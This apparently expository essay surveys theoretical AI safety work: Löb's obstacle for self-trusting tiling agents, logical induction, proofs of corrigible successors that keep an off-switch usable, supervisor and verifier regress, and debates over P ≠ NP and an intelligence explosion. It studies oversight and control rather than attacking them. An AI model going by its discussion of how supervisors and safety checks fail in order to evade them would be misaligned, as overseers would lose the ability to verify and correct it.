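A Gödel machine can replace itself with a new program that also acts on proofs, but it must first prove that the new program's proofs will lead to good actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed that the obvious approach fails even if the new program is an exact copy of the old one. They call an agent "tiling" if its decision rule approves building very similar agents with the same goals, as one tile repeats across a floor. According to LessWrong's entry on *tiling agents*, the first agent trusts the later ones because it can prove that their conclusions will be true.

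### An agent that cannot vouch for its copy

Suppose a parent agent runs the chemical plant. It reasons in a formal theory T and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, meaning that the valve stays shut. The parent is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't list the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will face new situations, but it knows that T will prove each of those actions safe. To approve the successor, the parent must still infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe", and it must do so within T.

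For every action the successor might consider, T would therefore have to prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". In 1955 Martin Löb proved that a sufficiently strong theory can prove "if S is provable in this theory, then S is true" only when it already proves S. The parent can therefore trust the successor about an action only if T proves that action safe. If an action would open the valve, a sound T can't prove that it is safe. The parent, reasoning in T, then can't rule out that the successor will prove this false claim and open the valve.

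The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Write □S for "T has a proof of S", and suppose that T proves □S → S.

1. Using Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves, write a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then S", or □L → S.
2. T can reason about its own proofs. If it had a proof of L, it would have a proof of □L → S. It would also have a proof of □L, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that T can reproduce. Together these give a proof of S, so T proves □L → □S.
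3. T proves □S → S by assumption, so it also proves □L → S.
4. That is the sentence L, so T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, it also proves □L, and step 3 then gives S.

If S is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The plant's engineers may believe that T is sound and approve both parent and successor, but the parent has no axiom stating that T is sound. If the engineers add one, they create a stronger theory, and an agent that uses it can't vouch for its own copy either.

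### Ways around the obstacle

An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving each successor a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. An agent at level 5 can prove that the conclusions of an agent at level 4 are true, so it can build one. That agent can build one at level 3, and so on down to level 0. The agent at level 0, the fifth successor, can still run the plant, but it can't approve another successor that acts on proofs.

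An agent can easily start at a higher level. At level 10¹⁸, it could go through a billion changes and still have almost all its levels left. It could even start at an infinite level and choose a successor at any finite level, but every such descent ends after finitely many steps. The limit is therefore less of a practical problem than it first appears. A stranger consequence is that each generation must accept fewer arguments than its parent, even though the reason for building a successor is usually to get a better reasoner. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledged that their technical methods avoid the obstacle but only partly explain how a rational agent should regard its own reasoning.

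Another method, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory has a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number, and an agent acts only if it can prove that the valve will stay shut for the next κ steps. When a successor proves this, the parent may conclude only that the valve will stay shut for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. Adding the parent's own step gives κ steps, which is the proof the parent needs to build the successor. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because the parent's conclusion is weaker than the claim the successor proved.

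This method suits rules that must hold at every step. No agent in the sequence can prove in one theorem that the valve never opens, but an engineer outside the system can see that it stays shut for any number of steps. The method works poorly for tasks that an agent may put off.

For such tasks, unlimited self-trust would be dangerous. Suppose an agent has to press a reset button at some point, and it trusts any successor that acts only on proofs that someone will press the button. Today's agent can leave the job to tomorrow's agent, which can leave it to the next, and nobody ever presses the button. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described this "procrastination paradox" in 2014 alongside the Löbian obstacle. Designers need a rule that permits safe rewrites but not this kind of reasoning.

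### Proofs of limited length

A real agent can search only for proofs up to some length, so it might need to trust its successor only about short proofs. For any particular n, T can prove that none of its proofs of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. A proof that checks every candidate would be exponentially long in n, but in 1986 Pavel Pudlák showed that there is a proof whose length is only polynomial in n.

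A proof with n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols. T can't define truth for all its formulas, but it can define truth for formulas of limited size. It can then show that the axioms are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, so no proof of this length contains the line "0 = 1". The definition of truth gets longer as the limit rises, so each n needs its own proof.

For some standard theories, these proofs must also be at least n symbols long, up to a logarithmic factor. A parent that can search proofs of up to k symbols therefore can't vouch for a successor whose limit is much higher than k. Bounded trust is possible, but it doesn't let a self-improving system rely on much longer proofs in each generation than in the one before.

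Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem (2016) rules out a single argument that covers all limits on proof length at once. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "controller number k is safe". Suppose T proves that, for every large enough k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then T already proves p(k) for every k beyond some point. The proof follows the five steps above while tracking proof lengths. It works because writing the number k takes only about log k digits, so when k is large, all the steps fit within k symbols.

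The obstacle therefore returns for agents with limited computing power once their proofs are long enough. This doesn't conflict with Pudlák's result, which provides a separate proof for each limit on proof length. One such proof might be enough for an agent whose successors never use proofs longer than a million symbols, but finding and checking it could take more computation than the successors' own work.

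### Probabilities in place of proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left the problem open for agents that act on probabilities. An agent can check proofs suggested by an untrusted program, but new evidence can make a likely conclusion unlikely. For example, a report that the valve is new makes an action look safe until the agent learns that the valve's seal is cracked. As with heuristic arguments, whoever chooses the evidence can mislead the agent.

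Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI offered a theory of such probabilities in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises them every day. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, and the algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

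For example, suppose that every odd-numbered controller in an endless series is safe, but the safety proofs get longer and longer. If the market kept pricing these safety claims at 60 cents, a trader could buy a share in each and gain 40 cents whenever a proof was found. The prices must therefore approach $1, even if the proofs take much longer to find.

The market also has a kind of self-trust. Roughly, given that its future probability for a statement will be above 90%, its present probability for that statement is at least about 90%. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the market assigns on day n to T having no proof of a contradiction of at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the market can assign 99.9% probability to a statement that T can't prove.

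The algorithm is far too slow to use. It calculates what each trader could lose by checking the ways in which the traded statements might be true or false, and 300 statements can have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. It must also search for suitable prices. The guarantees concern the long run and don't include a day by which the probabilities become reliable. They allow any finite number of bad estimates, which is a serious weakness when one bad rewrite could be permanent.

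Logical induction is a theory of belief, so it doesn't determine which successor an agent should build. More recent work on tiling is about when an agent that maximises expected utility would choose to keep its own decision rule. A 2025 result by Abram Demski and two colleagues assumes, among other things, that the agent can rely on its future self to choose the best action. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens if that assumption is only approximately true.

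If the agent's expectation is wrong by at most ε, it may see some advantage in modifying itself, but never more than ε. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.01, the agent would see any rewrite that would leave it worse off by more than 0.01 as a loss. The error doesn't grow in the proof, but it remains. It has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, and the bound has to hold in every situation that a self-modification could bring about. Even then, the result shows only that the agent would keep its present way of deciding, which is desirable only if that way of deciding is good.

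### Does the obstacle matter for real systems?

Critics of the tiling research argued online in 2013 that program analysis works well in practice despite undecidability, so people building real systems needn't worry about a theorem on self-reference. Defenders answered that the obstacle is a missing axiom, not undecidability. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and designers can avoid it by choosing a program they understand. The parent in the tiling problem has already chosen its successor and knows all of its code, but it still can't approve the successor because program analysis can't supply the axiom it lacks.

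The defenders are right about the logic. Engineers who verify a proof checker meet the same obstacle and get past it by using a stronger theory. In 2006 John Harrison used his theorem prover HOL Light to check a proof that its own logic is consistent, but he first had to strengthen that logic with an extra axiom. Without the axiom, he could prove only that a weaker version of the logic was consistent. In both proofs, the theory he used was stronger than the one he proved consistent. This caused him no practical trouble, because he could decide for himself whether to accept the extra axiom.

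A self-improving system faces the obstacle only if it has to make that decision without people. Suppose the plant's designers install a fixed proof checker for T and let the system rewrite everything else. Every version then acts only on proofs in T, and the designers need to trust T only once. The system never has to prove that T is sound, because it never replaces the checker. Some researchers would prefer to study systems like this, where a fixed upper level supervises a part that can become very capable. The drawback is that the system can't adopt a better theory or rebuild its checker without help.

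Defenders also argued that risk accumulates over many small changes. If a person's brain ran as an editable computer program, they said, a billion edits based on ordinary judgement would probably leave that person with very different values or stop the brain from functioning. This supports formal checking, but it doesn't show that each version has to confirm the reliability of a checker like its own.

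Yudkowsky compared the tiling paper to a description of perfect chess play with unlimited computing power. That description is far from a working chess program, but someone who couldn't give it would be confused about what chess is. A commenter objected that the paper's model of AI might be one of ten billion roughly equally plausible models, so work on it was unlikely to be relevant. Yudkowsky replied that even a wrong formal model is useful early on, because it lets people say exactly what it fails to do.

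### Corrigible successors

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) avoids the problem of trust by having every successor inherit the parent's goals exactly. The agent gets separate scores for waiting for human approval, keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, and adds them up with weights that put safety first.

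For example, let the weights be 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 in that order. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting gains 14 points. Waiting could lose at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for irreversible effects and 2 for the task, or 13 in total, so the agent always waits. The argument is correct, but its premise already assumes most of the conclusion, since any agent that gets enough reward for waiting will wait. The hard part is training a system that has these goals, and Nayebi says that the remaining challenge is to learn the scores accurately.

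The guarantee holds over many steps only if the agent is extremely short-sighted. Let γ be the discount factor, the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today. The proof requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the weights when task scores lie between −1 and 1. This is possible only if γ is below 1/9, a stricter limit than Nayebi's calculation of 1/3 at most. The limit is stricter because the margin for irreversible effects is smaller than that score's own weight, while B is more than four times that weight, since the three weights above it are all larger. Agents trained for long tasks often use a γ of around 0.99.

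Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards when γ is larger. This would help only if it shrank later rewards relative to the present one, since shrinking all rewards equally shrinks both sides of the condition. The bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of steps. With γ = 0.05, the bound for ten steps contains a factor of more than 500 billion, so the agent's errors would have to be tiny for the bound to be below 1.

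A further guarantee, that people benefit overall, requires the worst expected task score among safe steps to be at least as high as the best possible score. This can happen only when the two scores are equal, and the theorem then allows no error.

Nayebi also considers an attacker who changes the agent's goals. No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules of corrigibility. The proof uses the same halting argument that rules out a perfect safety checker. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can consult an oversight method such as debate, if the agents can too. He thinks people are unlikely to restrict the kinds of agents they build, so he proposes checking only a limited number of steps.

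A limit on the number of steps makes the question decidable, but Nayebi also claims that a randomised checker can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. The second claim can't be right in general under standard assumptions. If the environment sets the plant's 300 signals by tossing coins and the agent is the original controller, the probability of a violation within one step is zero exactly when the controller has no bad input, and deciding that is coNP-complete.

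Random testing works if violations are impossible or reasonably common. Nayebi's checker adds random noise to the answers it receives to protect trade secrets and user data, and this noise makes very rare violations even harder to detect. His proposed audit, which reveals only "safe" or "unsafe", could still be useful for failures common enough to find by sampling.

### Does a safety certificate survive the next change?

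Gumbau Mezquita goes further and claims that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety. He models self-modification as a fixed procedure that turns each program into its next version. He assumes that the next version's behaviour depends only on what the current program computes, not on how its code is written. He also assumes that the procedure turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never produces output counts as unsafe and stays unsafe.

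Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status stays the same after the next change. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same safety status is a semantic property.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the change. His own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification removes its answers to all inputs except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for all of them. Whether the current program is safe is undecidable, but his conclusion concerns only programs already known to be safe.

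A system can also keep changing while its safety stays easy to prove. Suppose the plant's controller learns a new task every day, but every command to the valve goes through the same interlock. The controller's behaviour never stabilises, but one proof about the interlock covers every version of the controller. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes avoids his theorem, but says that this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. The loss depends on the restriction, and is very small for an interlock on one valve.

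In his "verifier regress", he argues that an AI adequate to supervise another advanced AI must be as general as the system it checks, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. The theorem assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself in a way that can destroy its safety. A small proof checker doesn't modify itself, and it can check proofs about programs far more complicated than itself. The regress is a better argument against relying on a chain of supervisors that all keep learning, because nobody has checked the one at the top.

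The preprint also makes a practical point that doesn't depend on undecidability. Checking a new version takes time, and a version that starts work before the check is finished runs without a certificate until then. The plant can avoid this by keeping the old controller in charge until the check is done, but that may be harder for a company whose competitors don't wait.

### When a self-modifying learner stops learning

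A system that modifies itself may also damage its ability to learn. Charles Wang, Keir Dorchen and Peter Jin examined this in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025). Their agents can change several parts of their own design, including the set of models they choose from. A larger set makes it easier to fit the training data, so an agent that tries to maximize its immediate score has a reason to keep enlarging it. But as the set grows, a good fit becomes a weaker predictor of how the agent will do on new data.

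Suppose the plant's controller chooses from 2ᵈ possible rules by testing them on n random examples. The measured error rate of every rule must be within five percentage points of the true one, with at most a one in a million chance that any is not. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 17,000 examples are enough if d is 100, and about 140 million are enough if the controller has rewritten itself so that d is a million. If d grows faster than the supply of data, the guarantee eventually disappears.

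Wang and colleagues prove that self-modification preserves guarantees that hold for every data source if and only if the capacity of all the models the agent can reach has a fixed limit. Capacity here is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples a set of models can label in every possible way. The condition follows from a standard theorem of learning theory, which assumes that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging source. A plant that changes as its controller changes would violate that assumption.

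The "only if" half is also a worst-case result. Large neural networks can memorise enormous training sets and still do well on new data, because real-world data have a lot of structure. An agent that exceeds the limit may therefore still learn well, but without a guarantee that covers every source of data. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the model's capacity below a limit that depends on the amount of data. The agent can check both conditions without proving anything about its successor's reasoning, but these checks can't rule out rare failures.

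## Whether P ≠ NP limits self-improvement

The argument about accumulating risk assumed an AI that makes a million or a billion useful changes to itself. If each improvement made the next one much harder to find, the AI might stall after a few generations, and people would have far fewer successors to check. In 2012 Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, argued that complexity theory gives a reason to expect such a limit. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had set out the case for an "intelligence explosion", a rapid series of machines that each design a more intelligent one.

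### Chalmers's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at every such activity could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could do the same. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
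2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If so, there will soon be superintelligence, meaning AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

By "soon" he means within decades, and he allows centuries for the first premise to come true. He also assumes that no war, decision to stop or other obstacle prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to build others.

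The second premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, "a method that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers thinks that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible, since people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm soon after they get it to work.

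The third premise relies on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only over a limited range, such as 100 generations, provided that the total increase amounts to superintelligence. He also shows that the argument works without a general measure of intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, helps a system to build successors with more of that ability and is correlated with other abilities people care about.

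However, a figure such as 10% depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers notes that if the argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first, where repeated doublings become equal steps. The scale must therefore roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

### McDermott's theorem

McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, objected that a series of improvements can approach a limit if each is much smaller than the one before. In a companion note, *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), he made the stronger claim that no extendible method exists unless P = NP. The journal printed a faulty draft of his response because of a misunderstanding with the editors, so he put a corrected version online.

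According to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, his formal definition requires each step of improvement to produce a program that solves, in polynomial time, every instance of an NP-complete problem up to a size that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

A proof can be reconstructed from that summary. Take SAT as the NP-complete problem, and suppose that the program produced by step k solves every formula with up to k symbols. Someone who wants to solve a formula with n symbols can then:

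1. run the improvement method for n steps;
2. give the formula to the program that comes out;
3. report that program's answer.

If each step takes at most n³ operations, the n steps take at most n⁴. If the final program also runs in polynomial time, the whole procedure solves SAT in polynomial time for every n, so P = NP.

The proof works only if a single polynomial bounds the running time of every step. Suppose instead that each step takes twice as many operations as the one before. Running n steps then takes about 2ⁿ operations, which is no faster than trying every assignment. Such a method could keep improving its programs forever even if P ≠ NP, but each step would soon take too long to run.

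One polynomial must also bound the running times of all the programs. It isn't enough for each program to run in polynomial time, because a program that handles only formulas up to some fixed size meets that condition trivially. For example, an exhaustive search through 300 variables takes at most a fixed number of operations, about 2³⁰⁰.

The proof fails if the steps can take unlimited time, because the method could then write out a table of answers to every formula up to a given size, and the program would only have to look them up. When the steps must be fast, the method doesn't have time to write a program that large. If the steps could take unlimited time but the programs still had to be small and fast, a different unlikely conclusion would follow. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if small, fast programs existed for SAT formulas of every size, an infinite series of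 complexity classes above NP would collapse to its second level. Few complexity theorists believe that it does.

With these conditions, McDermott's theorem is sound. If P ≠ NP, no method can use a polynomial amount of computation to keep producing, forever, fast programs that solve all instances of larger and larger NP-complete problems. Chalmers's definition requires much less than this. The theorem also does not limit the first 100 generations, because complexity theory applies to infinite families of instances, and any finite number of improvements is compatible with P ≠ NP.

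A more recent claim had a similar history. Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that producing human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) uses this case to show how restating a purported proof precisely can help identify its flaws. It also finds that many sceptical arguments that seem to be about what a machine can compute are really about what it can learn.

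### Outperforming people without solving SAT

Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed with McDermott that P probably differs from NP, but denied that this counts against an intelligence explosion. They argued that an explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, and people can't solve arbitrary large SAT formulas quickly either. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott agreed with this reply.

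McDermott had other objections, which the reply doesn't address. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012) describes his doubts about whether programming, artificial evolution and hardware are extendible in practice. For example, breakthroughs in hardware design are sudden and unpredictable, so designers can't count on each chip leading smoothly to a better one. These doubts are about how far existing methods will go, so they would remain even if somebody proved that P = NP.

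In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers wrote that "small finite extendibility is enough". The original method only has to get from human-level AI to something slightly better. He expects the more intelligent systems to then invent new methods, so the first one doesn't have to extend all the way to superintelligence. He answered the objection about shrinking improvements by pointing out that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount δ. This answers the charge of a logical error, but leaves open whether each machine could design a successor that much better. Chalmers accepted that his case may depend largely on this question, and was disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

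He also argued that superhuman ability doesn't require better algorithms. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond any person, even if it reasoned no better than they did. Complexity classes don't reflect differences of this kind, because making a computer 160 million times faster doesn't change which problems it can solve in polynomial time.

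Another commentator, Selmer Bringsjord, argued that ordinary computers can't build machines that compute more than any Turing machine can, and so can't reach superintelligence. Chalmers replied that minds within the same computational class can differ enormously in intelligence. If people are ordinary computational systems, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to one class, and nobody has shown that Einstein was near the top of it.

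Yudkowsky wrote in an online discussion that he had never expected a superintelligence to solve NP-hard problems, and that his picture of an intelligence explosion never required it to, except in trivially small cases of perhaps 20 variables. He was replying to a participant who had read his earlier comments as claiming that the problems on the way to an intelligence explosion are easy in principle and small enough that growth rates don't matter. The participant wrote that both claims need support.

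Neural networks provide some support for his view. Finding the best possible weights is NP-hard even for some very small networks, yet training produces useful weights for networks with billions of them, because it doesn't have to find the best. AI developers can therefore make progress on a problem even if it is NP-hard in the worst case, though this doesn't show that an imperfect solution will be good enough for every later improvement.

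P ≠ NP is a more serious obstacle to proving that self-improvement is safe than to self-improvement itself. A developer who only wants a more capable successor can accept approximate solutions and ignore the cases where the method fails. A guarantee that the successor never takes a prohibited action has to cover those cases too.

### Small advantages and constant factors

*Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes a broader argument than McDermott's. In that argument, a superhuman AI could exist but would do only slightly better than people, because most important tasks are NP-hard or worse. Even the best agent could solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and the slightly larger rewards for doing so would have only small effects on the world.

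The second step is true of exhaustive search. If solving a problem with n variables takes 2ⁿ operations, a million times more computing power adds only 20 variables. But a better algorithm can make a larger difference, even if it isn't polynomial. With 10²⁰ operations, a method that takes 2ⁿ operations can handle 66 variables, while one that takes 1.3ⁿ can handle 175. An agent may also be able to change the problem. The essay's example is warehouse robots, which can avoid difficult vision problems if somebody puts barcodes on the floor.

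The essay also argues that small advantages can bring large rewards. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882. Under the rating formula, the program would average 0.94 points per game against him. If we treat this as a 94% chance of winning each game and ignore draws, the program would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. An advantage can also grow over time, as when an investor reinvests profits. And once a program plays Go at world-champion level, its owners can copy it to other computers, whereas finding and training a human champion takes a pool of millions of children and at least 15 years.

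These examples show that a machine's small lead in ability can have large consequences for its competitors, but not that the lead will grow. A program that was always 5% better than its competitors might take over a market without ever designing a much better successor.

The essay compares animal brains to show that improvements can have large consequences despite diminishing returns. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Because so much human behaviour has roots in other animals' behaviour, each extra neuron probably added less than the one before. Yet people have changed the planet far more than cats have. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that diminishing returns make an advantage unimportant, but it is poor evidence that machines will improve quickly, because evolution took millions of years to produce the human advantage.

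### Diminishing returns

The rest of the objection concerns the rate of improvement. Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, giving the example of a 10% improvement followed by 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Improvements that keep halving like this compound to a total gain of only about 21%. If they shrink more slowly, with the nth equal to 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the total gain has no upper bound, but a hundredfold increase would take on the order of 10²⁰ generations.

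The writer and technologist Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of designing an intelligence probably rises faster than the level of intelligence sought. In a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he says that if the difficulty grows with the square of that level, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a new AI 70% as intelligent as itself. The essay replies that the AI could at least copy itself, and the copy would be 100% as intelligent.

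Naam's figure also conflicts with his own assumption. A team of intelligence 1 that builds an AI of intelligence 2 has completed a task of difficulty 2² = 4. If the AI can do twice as much work in the same time, it can complete a task of difficulty 8, and so can build an AI of intelligence √8, or about 2.8, which is 41% above its own. The next generations reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and the series approaches 4. Growth therefore levels off in this model, as Naam concludes, but at a higher level than his example suggests.

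This result holds only because every generation starts its design from nothing. If each generation instead keeps the existing work and adds its own, the AI of intelligence 2 adds 8 units of work to the existing 4, which gives 12 units and an intelligence of √12, or about 3.5. The next two generations reach 5.1 and 6.8, and the gain per generation rises toward 2.

More generally, suppose reaching intelligence x takes a total of xᵃ units of work, and a system of intelligence x works at a rate proportional to x. If all work builds on earlier work, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to x²⁻ᵃ. The table gives the result for several values of a, and for exponential difficulty.

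| Total work needed to reach intelligence x | Growth over time |
|---|---|
| √x | Faster than exponential |
| x | Exponential |
| x² | Equal gains in equal times |
| x³ | Ever slower, in proportion to the square root of time |
| eˣ | Roughly logarithmic |

None of these has an upper limit, but only the first two look like an explosion. The model also leaves out hardware growth. *Complexity no Bar to AI* criticizes Naam for holding computing power fixed in the same way, and adds that an intelligent system might obtain more. The result also depends on the assumed working rate. If doubling a system's intelligence made it four times as productive, growth would be exponential even when the difficulty rises with the square.

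Complexity theory doesn't determine which row of the table describes AI research. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion, partly because good ideas become harder to find, one slow component can delay all the others, and physical resources are limited. Computer chips illustrate the first reason. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip had risen more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s. The doublings continued because the industry kept employing more researchers. This evidence shows that returns diminish, but it doesn't settle whether progress would slow, because an AI that could do research might supply the extra effort itself.

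Yudkowsky accepted that this was the central question. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* summarises his attempt to work out what returns a system gets from investing in its own thinking, and whether reinvesting them leads to explosive growth or growth that dies out. One piece of evidence he used was the increase in brain size among human ancestors. A larger brain uses more energy, so the long increase suggests to him that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because better-organised brains made better use of it. This evidence concerns biological brains under natural selection, and AI research may not have the same returns.

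Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers more direct evidence and concludes that if AI systems took over AI research, feedback between better software and faster research could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. In the model above, this happens without new hardware if doubling the total research effort at least doubles the software's research ability.

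The most direct evidence would therefore come from measuring how much research it takes to double the efficiency of AI software on fixed hardware, and whether that amount rises faster than the AI systems' own research output. Figures for how much code or research AI systems produce are easier to collect, but they can greatly overstate the acceleration. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go at most ten times as fast. The gain could be smaller if the remaining work included experiments that needed scarce computing time. Scores on a fixed set of tasks show that a new system is better, but not how much research the improvement took.

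## Why complexity theory has had little place in AI safety research

In a LessWrong discussion of a 2012 journal issue, one reader called McDermott's response to Chalmers the most relevant article in the issue. The reader was surprised that so few people had analysed the computational complexity of "friendliness" and self-improving AI.

The reader's main example was the "space of possible minds". Writers on Friendly AI often argued that friendly minds fill only a tiny part of this space, so careless engineers would almost certainly fail to build one. The reader answered that evolution and engineering can reach only a small part of the space before the universe runs down, and that this part may look very different from the whole. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the reachable minds are any friendlier. A program that pursues a goal and one that pursues the opposite can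 differ by a single minus sign, and they are equally hard to build.

### The size of the field

When Aaronson wrote his essay for philosophers in 2011, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, listed 32 papers under computational complexity. Aaronson noted that most of them proved theorems about systems of logic. AI safety research had produced even less work on complexity. The clearest early example is McDermott's note, since Legg's 2006 theorem on predictors concerned program length and the limits of proof, not running time.

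The area has grown since, but it is still small. In 2025 Aaronson's group at the University of Texas at Austin had two PhD students and several undergraduates, and the Alignment Research Center describes itself as a small research group. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Complexity theory can have received only part of that. Probably dozens of people work on it, not hundreds.

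### Agents with unlimited computing power

The best-documented reason for the early neglect is that MIRI's researchers deliberately ignored running time. According to *MIRI's Approach*, they looked for problems they could not solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance if they had lots of computing power and very simple goals. They then kept the problems that few others were studying and that allowed productive mathematical work.

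*Unbounded analysis*, a page on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the method with computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that plays perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. The search is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon estimated that there are around 10¹²⁰ possible games, too many for any computer to search. But the program defines perfect play, and Shannon went on to consider practical programs that play imperfectly.

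MIRI's researchers thought that nobody could write a Friendly AI program even if computing power were unlimited. If that is right, a faster computer wouldn't help, because people don't yet understand what the program should compute.

The drawback is that this method discards the questions that complexity theorists study. With unlimited computing power, the plant's engineer would test all 2³⁰⁰ patterns, and a judge would not need debaters. These problems exist only because the person checking has limited resources. Some results about unlimited agents carry over to limited ones, as Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem did, but researchers can't count on this. An online critic of MIRI also expected general intelligence to come from practical tricks that look nothing like the simple unlimited models, and language models have largely confirmed this.

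Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records how MIRI defended its programme to outsiders in October 2013. Christiano, who had trained in quantum computing, was then developing a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, a problem in logic. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work, and thought Yudkowsky distrusted all statistical guarantees.

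Yudkowsky replied that he trusted such guarantees to the extent that their assumptions held. If 1,000 independent draws from a barrel had all succeeded, he would accept that the next had less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing. But he said a superintelligence would meet conditions unlike those it was tested in.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked whether a Friendly AI could safely include a visual system that had learned from data and that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said it could, if the learning algorithm was fairly well understood and the visual system only supplied information and made no policy decisions. He said a black box of evolving programs would make him much more nervous. They were arguing about when to demand proof and when to accept statistical evidence, and they hardly discussed how much computation either would take.

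### A property that nobody had defined

Complexity theorists also had no precise problem to work on. When a reader asked Aaronson in 2022 what the computational complexity of alignment was, he answered that most of the difficulty was in defining what it means to align one agent with another, and that any answer would be a whole subfield of computer science. Aaronson added in his slides *Reform AI Alignment* (2023) that scientists need either data or a clear mathematical theory to find out when they are wrong, and that alignment had neither until very recently.

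The lack of a definition of alignment explains why there were few theorems, but not why so few theorists worked on the subject, since they could have treated finding a definition as a problem to solve. Cryptographers once lacked a definition of a secure cipher too, and Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali supplied one in 1982. Under their definition, an eavesdropper with limited computing power should learn nothing from an encrypted message that they couldn't have worked out without it.

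Another possible reason is that AI researchers thought worst-case results had little bearing on real systems. There is some evidence that people held this view. Muehlhauser and Salamon's reply to McDermott relied on it, and one of Aaronson's readers pointed out that Amazon delivers parcels well enough despite the travelling-salesman problem. The view may have kept people out of the field, but this is only conjecture. Dismissing complexity theory on these grounds would also overlook its work on average-case hardness and cryptography.

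### Separate communities

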